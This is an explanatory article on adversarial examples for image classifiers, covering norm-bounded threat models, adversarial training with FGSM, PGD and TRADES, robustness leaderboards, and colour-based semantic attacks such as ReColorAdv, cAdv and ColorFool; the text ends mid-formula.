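# Adversarial training and certified defences against unrestricted attacks

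## What is an adversarial example, and what does a threat model decide?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on photographs that someone has altered on purpose, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to prevent this. One of their main methods is adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data. Another is the certified defence, which comes with a mathematical proof that no alteration within stated limits will change the label. Both have mostly dealt with alterations so small that people hardly notice them. An attacker can also recolour, warp or regenerate a picture, which changes it far more but can leave the object in it easy to recognise. Whether the defences help against these larger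 changes depends a good deal on which alterations their designers claimed they could withstand.

### Raising the loss

A computer stores an image x as a list of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. The network's parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's output is on an image x whose correct label is y. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all its probability to y, and large when it assigns y very little. Training changes θ to lower the average loss over a fixed set of images, whereas an attacker leaves θ unchanged and alters x to raise the loss.

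An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a classifier err. In one of the earliest demonstrations, Christian Szegedy and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the network AlexNet then labelled the picture "ostrich". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, a survey by Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), reproduces this example in a figure, with the pattern exaggerated so that readers can see it.

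### Norms and budgets

"Faint" needs a measure, and the usual one is an Lp norm. Write δ for the list of changes, one entry for each number in the image. For p ≥ 1 the norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, ‖δ‖ₚ is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, so L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single entry. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many entries changed. A norm-bounded attack must keep ‖δ‖ₚ at or below a fixed budget ε, and the images within this budget form a "ball" around the original.

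A common budget is ε = 8/255 in L∞. The denominator is 255 because image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under this budget, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything between 112 and 128. A red pixel with values (200, 30, 30) stays red. Turning it blue, (30, 30, 200), would require changing two of its values by 170 each, more than twenty times the limit.

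What the attacker does get is the right to use the allowance everywhere at once, in a direction chosen separately for each number. Consider CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image contains 3,072 numbers. If all of them move by 8/255, the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance about 1.74, out of a possible 55.4, while the L0 distance is as large as it can be. So "small" always means small in some particular norm. (The other collection that matters here is ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs whose usual benchmark has 1,000 categories.)

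Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such a slight change can do harm. A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the rise is about 96m, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work. They changed GoogLeNet's label for an ImageNet image using ε = 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

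### What a threat model fixes

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label, in which case the attack is "targeted". A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters completely, while a black-box attacker does not but may be able to submit images and see its answers. The paper recommends white-box testing, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

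Most of the difficulty in a threat model comes from the attacker's capabilities. They determine the perturbation set S(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 around x is one such set, and the set of all rotations of x by up to 30 degrees is another.

Once S(x) is defined, robustness can be measured. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated attack has searched S(x) for a version of each image that it mislabels. Because an attack can miss such a version, reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and is sometimes far above it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later and better attacks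 had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence whose designers claim robustness to L2 changes of norm up to 1.5. Someone who defeats it with a small L∞ change has shown that it may be of limited practical value, but has not refuted the claim, which did not cover L∞ changes. Likewise, if a classifier with an 8/255 guarantee mislabels a red car recoloured blue, the guarantee still holds, though it covers less than a buyer might have assumed.

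### Why researchers settled on norm balls

Researchers use the L∞ ball partly for convenience, because it is a box and therefore very easy to search. The gradient of the loss shows, for each number in the image, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger. Moving every number by ε in the direction that increases the loss is the best possible attack on a linear approximation of the loss, and it takes one step. If a longer search leaves the box, the attacker clips any number that is out of range back to its limit.

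Norm balls also remove the need for human judges. Checking whether a classifier is wrong requires the right answer, and an altered image does not come with one. If small changes never alter what a picture shows, the altered image keeps the original's label, and a computer can score millions of attacks unaided. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) describe distance as an approximate "oracle" for human perception in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*.

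Goodfellow and colleagues offered a principled argument for L∞. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so no sensible classifier should respond to changes below that step. The argument seems right for changes that small, but it does not support the assumption about labels at 8/255, which is eight times the step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose version of adversarial training became the standard, adopted the L∞ ball as a natural starting point and left more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity to future research. By the following summer, Gilmer and colleagues had found essentially the same rules in well over fifty papers.

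Carlini and colleagues offer a decent defence of using the norm-bounded threat model. They concede that it is "highly limited", but point out that it is precise enough to support careful work. They add that a classifier that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. On this view, withstanding those changes would not show that a system is safe.

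### Where the norm and the eye disagree

A small distance in norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to mean the same thing to a person, so robustness within a norm ball is only a preliminary test of a defence.

Staying inside the Lp ball is not necessary for an image to look harmless, since many harmless-looking images lie far outside it. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human viewer but, for most images, a large one in any Lp norm, because nearly every pixel value now describes a different spot. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured this for two small images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. The L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, about 28 times the usual budget.

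To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 online participants to choose one of ten labels for each image. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to mislead a network, and a third saw images altered by a comparable amount to mislead people as well. On CIFAR-10, the three groups were right 91%, 79% and 36% of the time with an L∞ distance of 0.1, and 93%, 89% and 57% of the time with an L2 distance of 6. Accuracy fell most on handwritten digits, from 95% to 3%, when a member of the team edited about 4.5% of the pixels by hand. Participants were confident in their wrong answers, which was reasonable because a few well-placed strokes can turn one digit into another.

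This second result seems to matter less than the first for the budgets in common use. An L∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255, and an L2 distance of 6 is more than three times the largest that an 8/255 change can produce on a CIFAR-10 image. Sharif and colleagues allow that lower thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people. The assumption that small changes keep the label may well hold at 8/255, but the tacit assumption that large changes can be ignored does not hold.

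### Attacks without a norm

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, left it behind explicitly. The conventional attacker looks for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer. Hosseini and Poovendran write F for the classifier and Ω for human vision, and ask for any image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

In an unrestricted attack, the change to an image can be any size, as long as people still see the same object and the classifier gives a different answer. An unrestricted attack that alters a meaningful property of the image, such as its colour, lighting, shape or texture, is called a semantic attack.

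*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that an attack start from an existing image, and proposed a contest in which a classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to the model and could submit any picture. For example, an attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture was unambiguously a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle". The model could decline to answer on any suspicious input, as long as it handled at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. A defence that remained unbroken for 90 days would win the main prize.

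More recently, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, complained that discussions of the subject lacked precision and supplied a formal definition. It begins with an image that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right, and a transformation that no pixel norm characterises. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets these conditions:

- The label that people most often give is the same before and after the change.
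- The classifier's label differs from it.
- People's average rating of how modified the image looks stays within a tolerance Δ of the rating for unaltered images.

This definition rules out pictures made from scratch, which Brown and colleagues allowed. Its first condition makes the change label-preserving, meaning that people still name the same object. Its last condition makes the change imperceptible, meaning that people do not notice the tampering, and is much stricter than anything in Hosseini and Poovendran. Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings for six published attacks, and none was imperceptible. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes much of what researchers call unrestricted attacks. The broader usage, which only requires an attack to preserve the label, fits the literature better.

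An unrestricted threat model may also fit real attackers better. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a deployed system whose attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Their counterexample is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automated copyright filter. The pirate can crop or re-film the broadcast blatantly, because the viewers are on the pirate's side and only want to see the fight.

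### Two ways out of the ball

Researchers can mean two different things by going "beyond Lp norms", and the two are easy to confuse.

They may mean replacing the ball with another bounded family. Chen and colleagues, for instance, apply one linear colour map to every pixel of an image. The map has twelve adjustable numbers, and one version of their attack keeps them within a fixed distance of the values that leave the image unchanged. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead bounds a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well. Images in either family may lie far outside the L∞ ball, but the perturbation set still has a mathematical description, so one can search it, train on it and perhaps prove things about it. The definition of robust accuracy stays the same except for the new S(x).

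The set may instead contain any label-preserving input. People must then judge which inputs belong, because no formula defines the set. An attacker cannot clip a stray image back into it, and people have to confirm that an attack succeeded. Some of these attacks are hard even to specify mathematically, and *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) gives fake eyeglasses, adversarial stickers and 3D-printed objects as examples. Nobody can compute robust accuracy over such a set, so researchers can report only accuracy against the attacks that someone has tried.

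Hosseini and Poovendran's paper combines a broad definition of adversarial examples with a narrow attack. The definition covers every image in which human vision recognises the same object. A computer cannot evaluate that condition, so the attack holds the brightness channel fixed and searches only over a shift in hue and a shift in saturation. If a classifier fails on these recoloured images while people still recognise the objects, it also fails under the broad definition. But withstanding every possible shift in hue and saturation would not show how the classifier behaves on warped or regenerated images.

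## How does adversarial training work, and what does it assume?

Before each parameter update in adversarial training, an attack alters the training images to increase the network's loss. The network then trains on the altered images with their original labels. The attack has to search the set of allowed perturbations for every image in every pass through the data, so the method needs a set that is quick to search, such as the L∞ ball.

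### From one step to many

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on a mixture of clean and altered images, but their attack relied on an optimiser too slow for routine use. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the one-step attack described earlier, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the losses for the clean image and x′, recomputing x′ as the parameters changed. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, this reduced the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so adversarial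 training has to search for hard examples.

FGSM looks at only one point in the ball, however, and a network can learn to handle that point and little else. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at larger budgets had no resistance to an attack that took several steps. Their remedy was to say first what training should achieve, and only then to choose an attack. The goal is the min-max objective:

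min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss on the most damaging image in the perturbation set S(x), given the current parameters. E is the average over images and their labels. The outer part is the search for parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. If the maximum is small enough for an image, no alteration in S(x) can change its predicted label. The formula contains no norm, so S(x) could in principle be any set.

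### One training step

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps. For CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2. One round of training goes as follows.

1. **Random start.** The attack adds a random amount between −8 and +8 to every number in the image. A value of 120 might become 117.
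2. **Gradient step.** The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If that direction is up, 117 becomes 119.
3. **Projection.** The attack returns any number that has strayed more than 8 from its original value to the nearest limit. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value climbs to 127 after five steps, overshoots to 129 on the sixth, and goes back to 128.
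4. **Weight update.** After seven rounds of steps 2 and 3, the network takes an ordinary training step on the result, θ ← θ − η∇_θL(θ, x′, y), averaged over a batch of images. The number η sets the size of the update.

Steps 2 and 3 together compute xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where α is the step size and Π projects back into S(x).

The weight update treats x′ as fixed, although a different θ would have led to a different x′. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a valid direction for reducing the maximum. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

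Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing images with much higher loss. For a handful of test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points in the L∞ ball. The searches ended at widely separated images, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The results are good evidence for this in the L∞ ball, but they come from a few images and don't rule out rare points with much higher loss.

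A network also needs extra capacity to benefit from adversarial training. It has to give the same answer throughout a box around each training image, which requires a more complicated boundary between the classes than separating only the images. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum needs no search at all. Let the score be w·x + b, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who adds δ changes the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. As before, the most damaging choice is to move every input by the full ε in a direction set by its weight's sign, δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which makes each term −ε|wᵢ|. Therefore

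worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁.

The attack reduces the classifier's margin, y(w·x + b), by ε times the L1 norm of the weights w. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), adversarial training therefore minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))), which penalises a large L1 norm.

Suppose an image with label +1 has 21 inputs, each measured from mid-grey. One strong input has the value 0.3 and twenty weak ones each have the value 0.05. A "broad" classifier gives every input a weight of 1, while a "narrow" one gives the strong input a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Let b = 0 and ε = 0.1.

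| Classifier | Clean margin | L1 norm | Worst-case margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.3 | 21 | −0.8 | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| Narrow | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Ordinary training selects the broad classifier, and adversarial training selects the narrow one. Each weak input adds 0.05 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.1, so using it reduces the margin under attack. The weak inputs are still useful evidence on clean images, so a classifier that ignores them will make more mistakes on those images.

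The penalty differs from ordinary L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In adversarial training the norm is inside the logistic function, so its effect shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, which does not happen with weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0025 was too large for their MNIST network, although adversarial training worked well with an ε 100 times as large.

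This analysis is exact only for linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether deep networks behave linearly between an image and its FGSM version, and found that they did not. The networks were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. So the L1 penalty is at best a guide to what happens in a deep network. The finding also helps explain why PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every small step, is the better attack to train on.

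### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective scores a network only on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors on those images into two kinds. The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The two add up to the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. Their training method, TRADES, gives each its own term:

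min_θ E [ L(f_θ(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(f_θ(x), f_θ(x′)) ],

where f_θ(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer on x and on the worst nearby x′, whether or not that answer is correct. In practice the second term is usually a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The true label y does not appear in it, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images.

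The setting 1/λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and stability. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, the same change lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, perhaps because the task is easier.

Zhang and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which accuracy and robustness conflict completely. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε, and the correct label alternates from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but an attack can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The conflict arises because every point lies within ε of points whose correct label is different, so the perturbation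 set contains inputs that should get another answer. The example does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict when the perturbation set is well chosen.

PGD training and TRADES are still the usual points of comparison. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes both as baselines in its robustness task.

### Results against the attack it was built for

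The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Because measured accuracy depends so much on the attack, researchers now compare defences under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) presents a public leaderboard that uses it. The first four rows below come from a late 2020 copy of that leaderboard, and the last comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). All are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, except TRADES, which has a very slightly smaller budget.

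| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

AutoAttack lowered the two early results, 45.8% and 56.6%, by only a few points. Four other published defences on the 2020 list scored below 2%. Adversarial training has held up against stronger attacks than its inventors used, unlike many other defences against small perturbations.

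Much of the later progress came from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images from generative models. The current leader uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and inserts an operator before each activation function to suppress small fluctuations of a feature around its average. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the network from Bartoldson and colleagues first and lists it with the same architecture as the MeanSparse entry, so the leader is probably a modified version of that network. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, though better networks may exist elsewhere.

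These gains take a lot of computing. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network on images of 32 by 32 pixels took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By fitting curves to many smaller training runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Such a long extrapolation is unlikely to be accurate in its details, but it suggests that more computation alone will not make networks fully robust.

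Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and found an average gap of 12 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from differences in architecture, since the average was 7.6 points when the robust networks were compared with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The current leading robust network is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

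Even this success does not fully extend to harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the most robust network scores 75.1% on clean images and 44.8% under attack. On ImageNet, the best figures are 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack, but the attack's budget is only 4/255.

### What the method takes for granted

To get from a low worst-case loss to safety against an actual attacker, one has to assume that:

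- the trainer can specify the attacker's perturbation set in advance;
- the inner search finds something close to the worst image in it;
- every image in the set keeps its original label;
- attacks at test time come from the set used in training.

No formula defines the set of changes an unrestricted attack can make, so the trainer cannot specify it. The trainer can instead pick a family of changes, such as shifts in hue and saturation, and run the min-max objective on it, but an attacker can still use changes outside that family.

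The inner search works better for some families of perturbations than for others. In the L∞ ball, PGD does well, but weaker searches can fail badly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, at a budget of 32/255, a one-step training method had exactly 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD training reached only 4%. A semantic family can be easier to search than a ball. Hue and saturation shifts, for example, have only two parameters, so a computer can try a fine grid of values. If an attacker is free to warp, relight or regenerate the picture, there is no agreed space to search and no boundary to project back to, so the trainer cannot know how much the search has missed.

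The assumption that an image keeps its label may not always hold, even inside the ball. Sharif and colleagues tested larger budgets, so their experiment did not settle whether labels hold at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on their best network and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. Attacks on robust networks seem especially likely to produce such images, presumably because the attacker has to change features that people also rely on.

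With unrestricted attacks, the labels are correct by definition, but only people can tell which images meet that definition. Any set of images that a computer can search may include some whose correct label has changed, such as a lemon recoloured until it looks like a lime. A network trained on such images with their original labels learns wrong answers.

Adversarial training assumes that test-time attacks come from S(x), the set of changes allowed in training. This is the assumption that fails most plainly, and the objective doesn't penalise errors outside that set. Robustness can still extend somewhat beyond S(x). The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on L∞ changes also withstood sizeable L2 changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply when L∞ changes were allowed to go just beyond the 0.3 limit used in training.

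The linear example shows how training can favour the wrong classifier for a different attack. Suppose the attacker darkens the whole image by subtracting 0.35 from every input. The narrow classifier's margin falls from 0.3 to −0.05, so it misclassifies the image. A third classifier could subtract the average of the weak inputs from the strong one, with a weight of 1 on the strong input and −0.05 on each weak one. Its margin is 0.25, and darkening the image evenly doesn't change it because the weights sum to zero. But its worst-case margin in the ball is only 0.05, compared with 0.2 for the narrow classifier, so training on the ball favours the narrow one.

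Enlarging the ball until it includes the new attacks does not work either. In the 2025 study, a PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 47% at a budget of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Turning the earlier example's red pixel blue needs a budget of 170/255. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker with any budget above half the range can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A ball large enough to include a blue version of a red car would therefore also include this grey image, and adversarial training would require the network to label it "car".

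## How do colour and other semantic attacks change an image?

A semantic attack restricts the kind of change it makes to an image, instead of how large the change is. It varies one property, such as colour, and keeps most of what people use to recognise the object, so it can make large changes while the object stays recognisable.

### Two numbers for a whole image

Hosseini and Poovendran created what Fazlija and colleagues call the first colour-based unrestricted attack. Psychologists had found that people give more weight to shape than to colour when they name an unfamiliar object, so Hosseini and Poovendran designed the attack to change colours and leave shapes intact.

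The colour attack represents each pixel by hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of red, green and blue (RGB). Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through green and blue back to red. Saturation is vividness, with 0 meaning grey. Value is the largest of the pixel's three RGB numbers. The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and keeps value fixed.

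A red pixel with RGB values (200, 50, 50) has a saturation of (200 − 50)/200 = 0.75. Moving its hue by a third of the circle turns it green, (50, 200, 50). This changes the red and green values by 150/255 each, almost 19 times a budget of 8/255. Lowering the saturation by 0.25 as well gives a paler green, (100, 200, 100). A hue shift alone doesn't change a grey pixel, because its saturation is zero.

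Applying the same shift to every pixel keeps the picture readable, because neighbouring pixels that were alike stay alike and the outlines remain visible. Giving each pixel its own random hue would produce coloured noise.

Two colours with the same value can still differ in how bright they look. The usual formula for converting colour to grey weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, which gives 95 for the red pixel above and 138 for the green one. A hue shift therefore also changes how light some regions look next to others, and converting the image to grey does not undo the shift.

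The attack searches by trial and error. Each trial draws a hue shift from the whole colour circle and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens, so garish and washed-out versions appear only in later trials. The attack stops at the first wrong label or after 1,000 trials. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's label. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a single trial caused errors on more than 14% of the images, and the full search cut accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

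Because the attacker can adjust only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation, they have little control over which wrong label the model assigns. When Hosseini and Poovendran aimed for particular labels, 35.4% of their attempts succeeded. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same method produced the chosen label only 1.2% of the time on ImageNet photographs.

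### ReColorAdv: one smooth map with limits

A hue shift treats every colour in the same way. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, generalised the idea. A norm-bounded attack adds a separate change to each pixel, whereas a functional attack applies one function f to all of them:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In the ReColorAdv attack, f maps colours to colours. Pixels of the same colour all get the same new colour wherever they are in the image, but different colours can change in different ways. For example, reds might darken while blues become greener.

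The attack stores f as a three-dimensional grid of colours, with a new colour for each grid point, and interpolates between the points. It limits how far any colour may move along each axis and penalises maps that move neighbouring grid points differently, so if greens become lighter, yellow-greens should too. It adjusts the grid by gradient steps to shrink the margin between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels. After each step, it clips any colour that has moved too far, much as PGD does with pixels.

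The RGB version of ReColorAdv can change each channel by up to a tenth of its range, or about 25/255. This is three times the usual limit on pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi justify the larger limit by arguing that people notice a uniform change less than scattered ones. It is still far too small to turn the red pixel green, so ReColorAdv recolours an image much less than the hue shift does.

Their preferred version uses the CIELUV colour space because distance in RGB is a poor guide to how different two colours look. CIELUV has one axis for lightness (L) and two for colour (U and V), arranged so that colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different. Each colour may move by up to 0.06 of the range along each axis. That is 6 units for L and, by the paper's scaling formula, 12 units each for U and V, although the text gives 3.

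Even a bounded colour map can produce odd pictures. If the grid is too fine along the lightness axis, the attack might turn the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so Laidlaw and Feizi made the grid coarser along that axis. The CIELUV version of the attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%, and the RGB version reduced it to 5.9%.

### Why a colour map and pixel noise reach further together

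An attacker can also recolour an image and then add small separate changes to its pixels. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that this reaches images that neither method reaches alone. Their theorem concerns a grey image with at least two pixels, each between 0 and 1, and compares three attackers:

- The noise attacker may change each pixel separately by up to ε₁.
- The brightness attacker may multiply all the pixels by one factor between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, where ε₂ is larger than ε₁.
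- The combined attacker may do the multiplication and then add the noise.

If some pixel is brighter than ε₁/ε₂, the combined attacker can make an image that is out of reach for both of the others.

The proof constructs an image that only the combined attacker can produce. In an example with a noise limit of ε₁ = 0.03 and a brightness limit of ε₂ = 0.1, the threshold ε₁/ε₂ is 0.3. The original image has two pixels, (0.5, 0.8). The combined attacker darkens both by 10%, to (0.45, 0.72), then adds 0.03 to the first, which gives (0.48, 0.72). The noise attacker cannot produce this image because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, more than the limit of 0.03. The brightness attacker cannot produce it either, because changing 0.8 to 0.72 requires a factor of 0.9, which would make the first pixel 0.45. In general, darkening by the full ε₂ changes a pixel of brightness b by ε₂b, which exceeds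 the noise limit whenever b is above ε₁/ε₂.

The theorem concerns which images an attacker can reach and doesn't establish whether any of them fools a classifier. It does imply that a defence that withstands noise and brightness changes separately may not withstand them combined. In Laidlaw and Feizi's test, pixel noise alone reduced an undefended network's accuracy to zero, so combining attacks makes a difference only against networks with some protection.

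### Keeping large colour changes plausible

ReColorAdv keeps its colours believable by making small changes. Three other attacks allow large changes, so they need a way to tell which colours an object could have.

Bhattad and colleagues get this information from a colourisation network that other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs. Their attack, cAdv, keeps the photograph's lightness and discards its colours. The network then recolours it using a few hints, which are colour samples at marked positions. The attack uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the wrong label. Shading and outlines stay in place because the lightness is fixed and the network has learned to follow the edges of objects.

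The hints also help preserve colours that are easy to predict. For each pixel, the network assigns a probability to every possible colour. The spread is narrow for a road, since roads are nearly always grey, and wide for an umbrella. Bhattad and colleagues divide the image into eight groups of similarly coloured pixels and take 50 true-colour hints from the four groups with the narrowest spread. The road then tends to stay grey, while the umbrella can change colour. With 500 hints, the attack had to match so many true colours that its results often looked unrealistic.

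The colourisation network's weights must stay fixed during the attack. Changing them made the attack easier, but the colours became unrealistic and often resembled those of the wrong class. In one case, a grey road turned blue and the classifier labelled a clearly visible car as a tench, a fish. When the target was "golf cart", a green tint spread over the whole picture. Bhattad and colleagues infer that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes. They also suggest that colour changes without lightness changes may be unfamiliar to the classifier, since most colour changes in natural photographs occur at edges.

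*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours images using a short list of rules instead of a learned model of colour. A segmentation network first divides the image into regions by assigning each pixel to a type of object or surface. ColorFool leaves people unchanged. It picks colour shifts for plants from a range of greens and yellows, and for water and sky from a range of blues and greens. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, may take any colour. Each recoloured region gets one random shift along each of two colour axes, and its lightness stays fixed. The shifts start small and grow with each trial until the classifier makes a mistake, so the attack needs no gradients.

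ColorFool's four protected categories cover the regions where a strange colour would stand out most, but they don't necessarily include the object that gives the image its label. A lemon on a table is in none of them, so ColorFool may turn it green.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, object that ColorFool's list rests on its designers' intuition, and that cAdv gives up too much by preserving the unambiguous regions. Their attack draws on colours that really occur. From a collection of labelled scenes, they built a library with 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 kinds of object and surface. For a new image, the attack picks a distribution at random for each kind that appears in it and mixes them in proportion to area. It then recolours the whole image with one formula:

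x′ = T(x − μ) + μ′,

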